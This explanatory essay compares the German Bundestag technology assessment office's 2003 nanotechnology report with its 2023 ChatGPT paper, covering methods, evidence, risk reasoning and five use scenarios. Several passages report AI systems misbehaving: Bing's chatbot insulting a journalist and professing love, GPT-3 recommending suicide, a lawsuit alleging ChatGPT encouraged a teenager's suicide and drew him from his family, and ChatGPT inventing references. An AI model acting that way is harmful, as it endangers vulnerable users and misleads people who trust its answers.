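# The German parliament's technology assessments of nanotechnology (2003) and ChatGPT (2023)

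## The parliamentary office and how the two studies were made

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, from its German initials) advises Germany's federal parliament on new technologies and their possible effects. In 2003 TAB published a report of about 450 pages on nanotechnology, which involves making and handling structures smaller than 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). In April 2023 it published a much shorter paper on ChatGPT and other large language models, which are computer models trained on very large amounts of text to continue and produce text. The American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot, the previous November. Both studies dealt with a new technology that had attracted large promises and fears and whose effects researchers had hardly begun to examine, but TAB carried them out in very different ways.

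### Technology assessment for a parliament

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's possible consequences, done to inform public decisions. Armin Grunwald, who became head of TAB in 2002, says it began more than fifty years ago, mainly because people increasingly recognized that technology also did harm. The US Congress was the first parliament to adopt it, and many European parliaments have followed since the 1980s.

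*Tätigkeitsbericht 2002* (2003), TAB's annual report for that year, explains what the office means by technology assessment. TAB explores what a new development could offer and the legal, economic and social conditions under which it could come into use. It analyses the likely effects in advance and looks for ways to use the opportunities and to avoid or reduce the risks. It then uses these findings to develop alternative options for politicians, a step the ChatGPT paper largely leaves out.

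The Bundestag decided to set up the office on 16 November 1989. TAB started in 1990 as a three-year trial, and in March 1993 the Bundestag voted unanimously to make it permanent. Parliament pays a research institute to run the office under a contract that comes up for tender every five years. Since 1990 that institute has been the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). According to TAB's report on 2023, the responsible committee again chose ITAS from September 2023, together with two partners that had been involved since 2013, IZT (an institute for futures studies) and the company VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik. The new contract runs until 2028, according to KIT's press release *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023). A TAB flyer (2025) lists Grunwald as head.

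In 2002, TAB had a head, nine researchers and two secretaries. It received about 1 million euros a year for its running costs, and roughly another million was available to commission work from outside institutes. The head is responsible for the scientific content, and nobody outside the office may give instructions on it. Grunwald, who is well placed to judge but is also an insider, regards this clear separation of the scientific from the political mandate as central to the office's success.

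### From a request to a printed paper

A study begins when a parliamentary group (the members of one party in the Bundestag) or a specialist committee sends a request to the Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment, which steers TAB. The committee has a standing group of rapporteurs, one from each parliamentary group. According to TAB's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2003* (2004), the rapporteurs discuss the political and scientific importance of each proposed topic with TAB and agree on priorities, and then the committee decides. The rapporteurs still prepare every decision about TAB. They usually meet once a month and aim for consensus, so a topic normally needs support from both government and opposition.

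Once the committee has approved a topic, a TAB team from several disciplines plans the study and proposes which questions should go to outside experts. The committee also has a say in these commissions because the Bundestag pays for them. TAB calls the commissioned expert reports (*Gutachten*) a core part of its project work. When interim results are in, TAB holds workshops with scientists and members of parliament, and often with interest groups, to clear up scientific disputes and bring out the political options while the study can still change.

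TAB then combines the results in a final report. The committee examines and comments on the report, consults whoever requested the study, formally accepts the report and decides whether to publish it. Final reports of full projects become Bundestag printed papers, which are numbered parliamentary documents. Other committees take these up, and some reach a plenary debate.

A full TAB project is meant for complex subjects that involve many fields and will matter for a long time. TAB also issues background papers, which document other work and do not have to go through the whole sequence. The nanotechnology study was a full project, while the ChatGPT study appeared as a background paper.

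### The nanotechnology report: six authors and five institutes

The sources disagree about who prompted the nanotechnology study. According to TAB's annual report for 2002, the committee commissioned it in May 2001 on a proposal from the FDP, the liberal party, then in opposition. Two of the study's six authors, Torsten Fleischer and Dagmar Oertel, gave different accounts in the same journal issue in June 2004. *Große Aufmerksamkeit für kleine Welten*, which Fleischer wrote with Decker and Fiedeler, also credits the FDP. In *Nanotechnologie in Forschung, Entwicklung und Anwendung*, Oertel writes that all the parliamentary groups on the committee suggested the study. TAB's annual report for 2003 names only the committee as the initiator. These accounts probably describe different steps of one procedure, in which one group makes a proposal and the others adopt it. The FDP version is the earliest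 and most specific, and the others do not rule it out.

The sources also differ slightly on when the project began. TAB gives June 2001, Fleischer and colleagues give September, and Oertel gives the autumn. At the end of 2002, TAB still expected to finish in spring 2003. The report is dated July 2003, and TAB presented it at a public event in the Bundestag that November. It became printed paper 15/2713 in March 2004, almost three years after the study was commissioned.

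The lead author was Herbert Paschen, who had headed TAB from its foundation until early 2002. With him worked Christopher Coenen, a political scientist; Reinhard Grünwald, a physicist; Oertel, a chemist; Christoph Revermann, a biologist; and Fleischer, who came from ITAS. Even so, the report rests "in large parts" on commissioned work, as Paschen, Coenen and colleagues (2003), in *Nanotechnologie*, acknowledge in their introduction. Five outside institutes wrote six expert reports between them, one of them jointly:

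| Institute | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| VDI Technology Centre, Düsseldorf | The scientific and technical foundations of nanotechnology (with Fraunhofer INT) |
| Fraunhofer INT, Euskirchen, an institute for the analysis of technological trends | Its share of the report on foundations; a report on possible uses of materials based on nanotechnology |
| Fraunhofer ISI, Karlsruhe, an institute for systems and innovation research | A report on information and communication technology; a report on the life sciences |
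| Basler & Hofmann, Zurich, an engineering and planning firm | A separate report on the life sciences |
| Institute for Ecological Economy Research, Berlin | The ecological, social and legal aspects of materials based on nanotechnology |

TAB ordered the report on foundations first, because it needed someone to structure the field before it could choose areas for closer study. It then chose new materials, information and communication technology, and the life sciences. For materials, it commissioned separate reports on the technical prospects and the consequences from different institutes. For the life sciences, it commissioned two reports on the same subject, which made it possible to compare them. None of the six reports' titles covers the far-reaching visions of nanotechnology, to which TAB's own report devotes a chapter. TAB seems to have written that chapter itself, since Fleischer and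 colleagues mention that Coenen had begun to write about visions in the TAB study.

The report relied heavily on outside work. Paschen and colleagues take their definition of nanotechnology from Basler & Hofmann, a Zurich firm. Their bibliography includes interviews that an employee of the firm held in October 2002, one of them at an institute for environmental medicine, and a study of semiconductor physics that another Fraunhofer institute had written for Fraunhofer INT. Some information could therefore have passed from a laboratory to a subcontractor, then to a commissioned institute and then to TAB before it reached a member of the Bundestag. This process provided specialist knowledge that no team of six could have had, but it put TAB further from the original evidence and required a good deal of trust in the institutes. Fraunhofer ISI, which supplied two of the six commissioned reports,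 was also not entirely separate from TAB, although this is not evidence of bias. It became the office's operating partner in September 2003, between the date of TAB's report and its presentation.

TAB also discussed concepts and interim results with the institutes while they were working. Paschen and his colleagues thank the institutes for these discussions.

### The ChatGPT paper: one author and two months

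In early February 2023 the same committee asked TAB to produce an overview of ChatGPT and similar systems within two months. The overview was to cover their technical, social and ethical effects, with a focus on education. Steffen Albrecht wrote the paper and was solely responsible for it. Colleagues at TAB, ITAS, the partner organisations and other European parliamentary offices helped with research and editing.

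Two months was too short for TAB's usual procedure. Albrecht (2023), in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, explains that technology assessment is geared to longer-term developments and that such a fast-moving subject forced TAB to depart from its normal methods. There was no time to commission expert reports, which TAB had called a core part of its projects, so Albrecht relied mainly on a literature search. Two online workshops supplemented it, one on 1 February with ITAS staff and one on 15 March with colleagues from EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices. Albrecht and colleagues also attended public events, online and in person. The paper uses some of what they heard there, including a remark by the linguist Emily Bender, from an online talk on 17 March, on why the term "language model" is misleading.

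Albrecht also drew on social networks and online media more heavily than is usual at TAB, because there was still little scientific literature on ChatGPT except on technical questions. Albrecht calls this a crowdsourcing approach, a term from an earlier TAB study. Crowdsourcing usually means asking many people to contribute to a task, but here it meant gathering what users, journalists and researchers were already reporting. Albrecht writes that the aim was less to establish secure scientific evidence than to collect a lot of knowledge and experience quickly, along with critical questions.

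Such sources are good at showing that something happens. The paper opens by listing texts that people had published under ChatGPT's name within a few months, among them a Christmas sermon, speeches in several German state parliaments and part of an episode of the television series *South Park*. The list is credible without a controlled study, but it cannot show how common such uses were or how well the system performed in them. A commissioned institute with a year to work might have found out. For the technology itself, Albrecht could use research papers, although many came from the companies that built the models.

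Albrecht stopped taking in new information on 24 March 2023, with few exceptions. That left only ten days to consider GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had presented on 14 March, one day before the second workshop. The paper is dated 21 April, and the committee discussed it in public five days later.

Because the models were so new and developing so fast, Albrecht also put less weight on concrete options for political action, which TAB counts among its basic tasks, and aimed to derive questions that others could use to keep observing and studying the models. The paper's main text takes up about 90 pages before the bibliography, compared with nearly 390 in the nanotechnology report.

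TAB evidently considered the experiment a success. In its report on 2023, TAB describes the ChatGPT study as a further impetus for "TA-Kompakt", a short format for especially topical subjects, and counts it as one of two such studies commissioned that year (the other was on nuclear fusion). The format has since become a regular product, and TAB's activity report for 2024 and 2025 (TAB 2026) has a section for completed TA-Kompakt studies next to the one for full projects.

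### Assessment as an "accompanying process"

Paschen and colleagues had two years and a budget for outside expertise for the nanotechnology report, but they still did not regard it as complete. In their introduction, they write that nanotechnology as a whole was still at an early stage, and that its techniques, its uses and the time each use would need varied widely. They argue that technology assessment in such a situation makes sense only as an "accompanying process", and they describe their own project as one part of such a process.

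Fleischer and colleagues explain this reasoning more clearly in their article. Consequences usually depend on specific products and the settings in which people use them. Analysts can study what a particular sunscreen does to skin, or what happens to its particles in a river. But most of what was called nanotechnology in 2004 was research that had not yet led to any product, which left what Fleischer and colleagues call a methodological gap between the research and questions about its consequences. They argue that demanding a full evaluation in advance asks too much of technology assessment, and that sweeping statements about nanotechnology as a whole oversimplify and end up arbitrary. They propose that analysts work alongside developers while the products take shape, and suggest borrowing roadmapping from company research departments to get from a field of research to particular applications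 that analysts can examine.

If this is right, someone has to return to the subject later, as products appear, to check the earlier expectations against them and fill the gaps in knowledge that the first study could only point out. The 2003 report recommends considering a monitoring programme that would follow the applications of nanotechnology and support political decisions. It also recommends that researchers regularly examine new developments for their effects on privacy and data protection. Oertel reports that by June 2004 the governing Social Democrats and Greens had included a monitoring programme among the demands of a Bundestag motion.

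It is hard to fault a study for leaving questions open when it describes itself as part of a longer process, but if nobody continues that process, only a snapshot remains. A full project, at almost three years from commission to printed paper, is also a slow way to follow any development. The argument from the lack of products still seems sound for nanotechnology in 2003, but the report's value depended in part on further work that its authors could recommend and not guarantee.

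The ChatGPT paper also left much of the work to later studies, listing questions for further observation, but for a different reason. Many nanotechnology products did not exist yet when the earlier study was made. ChatGPT was already a product, with a reported 100 million monthly active users by early February 2023, but it kept changing. OpenAI had updated the model behind it several times even before GPT-4 came out.

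## How the studies established what each technology could do

Before they could judge what nanotechnology was able to do, Paschen and colleagues had to decide what the word covered. No generally accepted definition existed in 2003. People used the term for a broad mix of techniques that overlapped with microelectronics, chemistry and biotechnology, and biotechnologists had worked with nanometre-sized structures for years without calling it nanotechnology. The working definition in the report has three conditions:

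1. Nanotechnology deals with structures smaller than 100 nanometres in at least one dimension.
2. It uses characteristic effects that appear in the transition between single atoms and larger pieces of material.
3. It involves deliberately making or manipulating individual nanostructures.

Under the condition about effects, a technique that works with tiny structures counts as nanotechnology only if it uses the changes in properties that come with small size. A metal particle of a few nanometres, for example, can stop conducting electricity or change colour, because its electrons can occupy only certain energy states, which depend on the particle's size. A large share of its atoms also lie at the surface, which makes it more reactive and lowers its melting point.

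DNA chips are small plates carrying many short strands of DNA that show which genetic sequences a sample contains. Although a strand of DNA is only about two nanometres across, Paschen and colleagues do not count DNA chips as nanotechnology in the narrow sense, because small dimensions are not enough without the new effects. They still discuss the chips because of their close connections with several areas of nanotechnology. In general, the study may include an application that fails the definition if it has interesting links to the core of the field or seems likely to grow into it.

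This is sensible for a survey, because a doubtful case takes up only a page or two. It is less helpful for statistics, where a paper or a grant is either counted or left out. Other bodies also defined the field differently. In *Innovations- und Technikanalyse zur Nanotechnologie*, Volkmar Dietz (2004) of the federal research ministry also includes anything made to a tolerance below 100 nanometres, which covers ultra-precise machining of much larger objects. Most of the German funding figures in the TAB report come from that ministry.

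### Counting papers, patents and money

To find out where Germany stood, Paschen and colleagues used counts from Fraunhofer ISI's commissioned report. The institute counted scientific articles in the Science Citation Index, a large database of journals. It also counted patent applications at the European Patent Office and international applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty.

| | Germany | United States | Japan | China | All countries |
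|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by publications | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Yearly growth in publications, 1996–2000 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 27.4% | 11.8% |
| Rank by patent applications | 2 | 1 | 3 | outside top ten | |
| Nanotechnology's share of patent applications, 1996–2000 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Yearly growth in patent applications, 1996–2000 | 46.2% | 65.8% | 39.3% | not given | 53.6% |

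Paschen and colleagues conclude that Germany held a strong position, and its rankings support this. However, its growth rate was average in publications and somewhat below average in patents. China stood out because nanotechnology already made up 7.7% of its scientific papers in 2002, compared with 4.7% in Germany.

The patent ranking needs more caution than the publication ranking. Paschen and colleagues point out that the data for 2000 were incomplete and that Canada's growth of almost 150% a year started from a very small number of applications. They defend using European applications by arguing that American companies are well represented among them because the European market matters so much to those companies. They offer no similar argument for Asian companies. German firms were applying at their home office, which may partly explain Germany's lead over Japan.

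A more basic problem with both counts is that it is unclear what they include. In their chapter on definitions, Paschen and colleagues remark that researchers in several established fields were rediscovering a connection with nanotechnology to improve their chances of a grant. If so, some of the growth in "nanotechnology" papers came from wider use of the word, but they don't mention this when they present the counts. They refer readers to Fraunhofer ISI's own report for the search method, and without that report readers can't tell whether papers on DNA chips are included. Counts of this kind also don't measure whether the research was any good or whether a company could make something from it.

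The public funding figures have a similar weakness. The research ministry's spending on nanotechnology rose from 27.6 million euros in 1998 to 88.5 million in 2002, with 112.1 million planned for 2003. Public funding from all German sources came to 153 million euros in 2001 and about 200 million in 2002. Oertel puts the 2002 figure next to the statement that Germany provided more than half of all public nanotechnology funding in the EU, but that statement is based on figures for 2001, when the EU total was 297 million euros. Most other European countries had no special programme for nanotechnology and funded it from general research budgets, where it is harder to identify, so Germany's share was probably somewhat smaller than it looked. The US federal government spent 422 million dollars in 2001.

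### Sorting applications by readiness

Paschen and colleagues sorted nanotechnology applications by stage of development, because counts of papers did not show which products members of parliament could expect, or when. They found that the applications closest to the market mostly came from "top-down" work, in which engineers keep shrinking existing microtechnology. They expected most applications of "bottom-up" work, which assembles structures from atoms or molecules, only in the medium or long term. They warned that any estimate of the state of development is rough.

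The most detailed example is Fraunhofer INT's list for the car industry. It covers the chassis, engine, body and equipment, and gives the technical maturity of each of several dozen applications. Nanoparticle fillers in tyre rubber were established, and manufacturers were still improving them. Anti-reflective coatings for instrument panels were also in use. A strong but easily shaped steel was in trials, and catalytic nanoparticles as a fuel additive were at the research stage. Self-healing paint was "long-term at best", and bodywork that reshapes itself very long-term at best.

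The list is useful because it puts the tyre and the self-shaping car body in the same table and shows clearly that they are at different stages. But the institute did not define the stages or date them, and it is unclear whether "future" is nearer or further away than "research". The entry for electrostatic exhaust filters has "potential for improvement" instead of a stage. Without dates, it is also hard to check later which judgements were wrong.

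Some of the successes were also old. Catalytic converters had used nanoscale particles of precious metal for decades, and Paschen, Coenen and colleagues (2003) acknowledge in *Nanotechnology*, the official English summary, that the same was true of many chemical products now classed as nanotechnology. These products show that the effects are real and useful, but they are little guide to how quickly a new idea would reach the market.

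Where measurements existed, Paschen and colleagues could compare predictions with test results, which is more informative than any of the stages in the table. Carbon nanotubes, for example, had long seemed the most promising material for storing hydrogen in fuel-cell cars. Their predicted capacity was more than 10% of their weight, but extensive tests achieved about 2%.

### How the ChatGPT paper explains the technology

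Like the nanotechnology study, Albrecht's ChatGPT paper defines its subject, explains the technology and surveys possible applications. Defining the subject was much easier this time because ChatGPT was a single product that anyone could open in a browser. Albrecht concentrates on the free version but also covers GPT-4 and related models. The survey of applications covers businesses, health, journalism and information searches, law and public administration, with a separate chapter for education and research.

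The ChatGPT paper does not compare countries by publications or patents, or systematically assign applications to stages of readiness. Albrecht considered it too early for well-founded statements about experience with particular applications. Stages would also have been harder to assign because the same product was already available for all of these applications, and the open question was how well it would perform in each.

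The technical explanation of ChatGPT starts with artificial neural networks. These consist of simple mathematical functions arranged in layers, with each layer feeding its results into the next. The network's parameters are the numbers that weight these results, and training adjusts them to improve the output. When a user types a question, the system turns the text into numbers and sends them through the layers to produce one word. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

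ChatGPT uses a kind of network called a transformer, which a team at Google presented in 2017. Earlier networks processed text in sequence, whereas a transformer can process a whole sentence or paragraph at once. Its "attention" mechanism detects connections between words that are far apart. Many of the calculations can run at the same time on graphics processors, which made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

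OpenAI trained its model in two steps. In pre-training, the model learned to continue pieces of text, much as a smartphone suggests the next word. The text came from web pages, digitised books and Wikipedia, and OpenAI treated all these sources as equally valid. In the second step, fine-tuning, people wrote sample answers and compared different answers from the system. OpenAI used these judgements to train another model, which helped to train the main one. Albrecht quotes an OpenAI developer who attributes much of ChatGPT's improvement to this conversational data.

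### Model sizes, electricity and the companies involved

Albrecht compares eleven language models in a table. These are seven of them:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | not published | not published |
| PaLM (2022) | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion |
| GLaM (2021) | Google | 1.2 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
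| Chinchilla (2022) | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience | 176 billion | 350 billion |
| Luminous-supreme (2022) | Aleph Alpha | 70 billion | 588 billion |

In the paper's summary, Albrecht gives 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens (words, parts of words or combinations of words) as the figures for the model behind ChatGPT. According to the technical chapter, those figures belong to GPT-3, while ChatGPT ran on a later family of models called GPT-3.5, for which the paper has no figures. The mistake matters less because size is a poor guide to ability. Albrecht notes that researchers did not yet understand in detail how model size, training data and computing power interact, and that some models got worse at certain tasks as they grew.

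The electricity figures are also for GPT-3. Albrecht reports an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for its training, about as much as 400 average German households use in a year. A footnote gives competing estimates of roughly 189 and 1,404 megawatt-hours, a more than sevenfold difference. The methods of calculation differed, and some necessary information was missing. The estimate for BLOOM, a model of almost the same size, was 433 megawatt-hours. Evidently, training took a lot of electricity and the amount depended heavily on how developers went about it, but the single figure in the main text looks more certain than it was. For the cost of running ChatGPT, Albrecht found only a rough guess of millions of dollars a month.

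The ChatGPT paper looks at which companies were developing the technology, whereas the nanotechnology report looked at which countries were. Albrecht cites a survey that traced the 24 best-known generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound or program code, to five companies: OpenAI, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, Meta, Runway and Nvidia. Universities had developed only two models without help from industry. (If the five companies made all 24, these two cannot be among them, so the counts do not quite match.) Companies had better access to data, computing power and experts than universities, and Microsoft alone had invested about 11 billion dollars in OpenAI.

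Of the eleven models in the 2023 paper's table, only BLOOM came from outside a company, through a publicly supported collaboration of about 1,000 volunteers. A list of the best-known models will, however, favour companies that are good at publicity. Germany appears once, with Aleph Alpha's Luminous, which did better than GPT-3 on some tests. The paper contains little else comparable to the country rankings of 2003.

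### The limits of 2023 and the record of 2026

Albrecht had direct evidence that ChatGPT was bad at logic and arithmetic. Several studies had found errors in its calculations, especially with large numbers, and in how it derived solutions. When asked whether ten kilograms of iron or feathers were heavier, it answered iron. It presented its wrong answers as if they were plainly correct. OpenAI soon tried to improve the system's mathematics, but Albrecht could not check whether it had succeeded. One explanation in the paper, from the linguist Noam Chomsky and colleagues, is that language models cannot form abstractions, such as general laws about what their training texts describe.

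Later events have undermined that explanation. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-approved statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the wording to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code with the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several separate programs checked the reasoning. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,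 reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The flaw in ChatGPT's answer about the feathers was not a permanent limit of language models. In January 2026 the developers of Lean recorded that AI had helped solve previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that an AI system had solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for students.

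Albrecht foresaw part of the solution, describing links between language models and other programs, such as the calculating service Wolfram Alpha, as a way around the models' weakness in mathematics. Albrecht also notes that invented answers are less of a problem in programming, because people can check code fairly easily. The same is true of proofs written in Lean, since programs check them and nobody has to trust the model.

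On factual accuracy, Albrecht cites a study in which larger pre-trained models gave truthful answers less often than smaller ones, and reports that ChatGPT made up plausible references and links. Researchers call this "hallucinating". The biologist Carl Bergstrom objects to the word because it makes a consequence of the design sound like an illness. The system produces likely text and has no model of knowledge to check it against. He thought more time and effort would not solve this without new approaches in AI research. Albrecht lists several approaches that developers were trying, including giving the system access to databases and having people rate whether answers were true.

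The Riemann proof does not show whether they have succeeded, because a model could be excellent at proofs and still invent quotations. Lean can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, but no set of rules can establish what a minister said.

The evidence on long conversations was thinner. In a long exchange with the journalist Kevin Roose, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing had insulted him and then declared its love for him. Other users reported similar behaviour, and Microsoft limited conversations to 5 rounds, later 15. Albrecht attributes the episode to Roose's manipulative questions and to small deviations that build up because each answer depends on the earlier ones. A correct proof of 17 million lines suggests that AI can now keep to a task for a very long time, though in a conversation no proof checker rejects its mistakes, and a journalist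 may encourage them.

ChatGPT had other limits because of its training data, which ended in September 2021 and were mostly in English. The system performed worse in many other languages. Studies also found biases, including a green and left-liberal leaning in ChatGPT's answers to questions from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice website. Researchers could not tell whether this leaning came from the training texts or from the fine-tuning.

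This dependence on input is the only limit that Albrecht explicitly calls inherent in the system or its architecture. According to the paper's summary, the output can only be as good as the user's instructions and the training data. Albrecht lists factual errors under the same heading but does not say as clearly that they are inherent. The principle is sound as a warning about bias, but it was wrong as an upper limit on what a model can achieve, since no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

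Albrecht treats the opacity of language models as a gap in knowledge that research might close. Experts knew how the models were built but could not explain why they worked so well, which made unwanted behaviour hard to correct. OpenAI added to the problem by keeping GPT-4's size and training data secret. By 2026 the models' results could be opaque too. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a news report from two days after the proof's release, notes that no human can read the proof's 17 million lines and that nobody yet understood why the argument works.

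## How the studies weighed benefits and harms

Both studies assessed effects that hardly anyone had measured. In the study on nanotechnology, Paschen and colleagues reasoned from substances that toxicologists already knew and compared new products with the ones they might replace. In the study on ChatGPT, Albrecht used scenarios, which describe possible future uses of a technology rather than predict them.

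### Polluted air and asbestos as guides to nanoparticles

People can inhale nanoparticles, swallow them or absorb them through the skin. Because there was so little research on manufactured particles, Paschen and colleagues turned to research on ultrafine particles in polluted air. These are also smaller than 100 nanometres, but are produced unintentionally, mostly by combustion.

Illness and deaths rise with air pollution, and researchers attributed much of this effect to ultrafine particles. A plausible mechanism was that macrophages, the immune cells that clear foreign matter from the lungs, have trouble taking up such small particles, which then settle in the lung tissue and can inflame it. This can make asthma suddenly worse. Heart disease also worsened in people who breathed the particles, and some of them died. Researchers did not know whether this happened because the particles passed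 into the blood or because the lungs released substances that act on blood vessels. If small size is what makes these particles harmful, manufactured particles of the same size may be harmful too.

The argument depends mostly on that "if", because exhaust particles and the titanium dioxide in a sunscreen differ in much more than their origin. One laboratory result in the report does suggest that size matters. Ultrafine titanium dioxide bound far more of a certain enzyme than larger particles of the same substance did, though this is far from showing that it makes anyone ill.

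Paschen and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses, describing the available results as limited, full of gaps and partly contradictory. They leave open whether findings about traffic fumes apply to particles from factories or products. They also cite an estimate that nanotechnology coatings release too little material in use to affect anyone's health. Even a dangerous particle does little harm while it stays fixed in a coating, because people are barely exposed to it, but wear or shredding may release it later.

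Paschen and colleagues were bolder in comparing carbon nanotubes with asbestos. Asbestos fibres cause scarring of the lungs, lung cancer or tumours in the lining of the chest and abdomen in some people, 20 to 40 years after they inhale them. Carbon nanotubes are also fibres that can reach the lungs, so Paschen and colleagues thought they might have similar effects. They add in the chapter that asbestos fibres are considerably larger, but repeat the comparison in the English summary without this caveat.

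The harm nanotubes can do turned out to depend largely on their length. A nanotube can be a few dozen nanometres wide but many micrometres long, like an asbestos fibre. In a 2008 study in *Nature Nanotechnology*, the toxicologist Craig Poland and colleagues injected nanotubes into the abdominal cavity of mice. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and tissue damage like that from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified one type of nanotube, MWCNT-7, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" on the basis of animal experiments. It found the evidence on other types too weak to classify them, and it had no studies of cancer in exposed people.

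The comparison with asbestos justified testing nanotubes, but it did not support a conclusion about all of them. If nanotubes acted as slowly as asbestos, cancers from exposure in 2003 would appear between 2023 and 2043, so a lack of recorded cases would not yet be strong evidence that nanotubes are safe.

### Solar modules and catalytic converters

TAB had evidence closer to measurement for two products, solar modules and catalytic converters for cars. The Institute for Ecological Economy Research in Berlin examined both, following the method of life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. The data were too poor to meet all the requirements of the official standard for such assessments.

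The new solar module used dye-sensitised cells, in which a dye on a nanocrystalline titanium dioxide electrode captures the light. The institute compared it with a module made of multicrystalline silicon, the most important type on the market. The main measure was energy payback time, the time a module needs to generate as much energy as its manufacture consumed. The last row of the table is a module's lifetime divided by its payback time, which is the number of times over it returns that energy.

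| | Dye, near term | Silicon, 2003 | Dye, future | Silicon, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 7% | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Lifetime | 10 years | 20 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| Energy payback time | 0.4–1 year | 1.9 years | 0.2–0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| Energy returned, as a multiple of energy used | 10–25 | about 11 | 25–75 | about 36 |

The dye module has the shorter energy payback time in both cases, although it converts much less of the light into electricity. Its lead over a whole lifetime is less certain. At the unfavourable end of the near-term range, it returns the energy used to make it 10 times over, about the same as silicon, and at the unfavourable end of the future range it does clearly worse than silicon. In the near term, it would also need nearly twice the area to deliver the same power. The dye figures rested on assumptions about a product not yet on the market,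 whereas the silicon figures for 2003 described modules already on sale.

Paschen and colleagues saw a positive sign for dye solar cells but thought it was too early for a final assessment. Dye and conventional solar modules consist of such different materials that the institute could not compare them simply by counting savings in material or emissions. It also had little information on emissions and no way to combine all the environmental effects into one score. The design of the dye cell was not yet settled either. Its usual dye contained ruthenium, which the institute considered neither scarce nor toxic. The solvents in the cell were a problem, but developers could probably replace them. Nanotechnology could also improve conventional solar cells, which would change the comparison.

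Catalytic converters were easier to assess because they had long used nanoscale precious metals. The institute compared five variants, including past designs and current developments. Smaller and more uniform particles work better, and manufacturers had learned to fix them in place so that they withstand heat and age more slowly. A converter therefore needs less platinum or related metals, which reduces pollution from mining as well as from the exhaust. The possible reduction ranged from 10% to 40%, depending on the pollutant.

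Decades of use had produced good figures on the benefits of catalytic converters. But converters also release some of their metal, and the institute found no informative studies on whether the ever smaller particles did additional harm.

Fleischer and Grunwald (2005) explain in *Innovationen in neuen Technikfeldern* that a life-cycle comparison usually assumes the new product does the same job as the old one, and that it needs data that hardly exist for new materials. Since Fleischer had co-written the 2003 report and Grunwald was head of TAB, their view of the method's limits was close to an official one. The method would have been even harder to apply to ChatGPT, which does not replace any single product.

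### Five scenarios for language models

Albrecht chose five scenarios from the areas that were attracting most discussion in early 2023:

| Scenario | Hoped-for benefit | Main concern | Experience by early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Minutes and status reports drawn from meetings, emails and chats | More stress and competition, now for highly qualified workers as well | IBM's earlier system Watson had disappointed many expectations |
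| Mental health chatbot | Help for people whom therapists do not reach | Unpredictable answers to people in crisis | A few studies, in which people checked the output |
| Automated journalism | Cheaper local news, translations and versions in simple language | Factual errors and disinformation | Most of the AI-written finance articles on the website CNET contained errors or plagiarism |
| Information search | A complete answer instead of a list of links | Missing sources and less practice in judging them | Microsoft's chatbot passed on a false report that Google's chatbot had shut down |
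| Public administration | Official information in everyday language | Unreliable or discriminatory answers | The Federal Central Tax Office and the city of Heidelberg already ran chatbots |

The mental health scenario shows the method best. Chatbots for people with psychological problems already existed, mostly as phone apps. They reminded patients of exercises from their therapy or tracked symptoms, and some people used the free ones instead of seeing a therapist. These programs followed fixed rules, or developers had trained them for this purpose. Albrecht asks what would change if a general language model replaced them.

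A chatbot can reach people in remote places, and some people who have felt stigmatised by doctors may confide more readily in a machine. It might also ease the shortage of therapists a little, although the German Ethics Council feared that it could give health services a reason to offer less professional therapy.

The evidence on language models was thin and mixed. In an online community where people with mental health problems support each other, users found AI-generated responses empathetic, and users in another trial rated them higher than responses from people alone. But people had checked the responses before they were sent, so these trials provide little evidence about how a chatbot would perform on its own. GPT-3 had also once recommended suicide. OpenAI had improved the safeguards since then, but because a language model generates words by probability, nobody could control exactly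 how it would respond to someone in distress. Albrecht also points out that a chatbot would need a connection to the user's social surroundings to respond properly in a crisis.

Automation bias could make all this worse, because a wrong answer does more damage when the reader doesn't check it. This bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's results uncritically and act on them, especially when they cannot see how the machine arrived at them. Albrecht expected ChatGPT's opacity, fluent writing and fame to each strengthen the tendency.

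Albrecht ends the scenario by questioning its starting point, the shortage of therapy places that such chatbots are often presented as solving. Someone who started from the illness instead would ask why more people are becoming ill, and might find that technology is one of the stresses involved. This is a fair objection to how the problem is usually framed, but it offers little to someone who needs help this week and cannot get an appointment.

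Later events support the main worry, to the extent that allegations can. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and it then encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, and other families have brought similar suits. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show that the chatbot harmed them.

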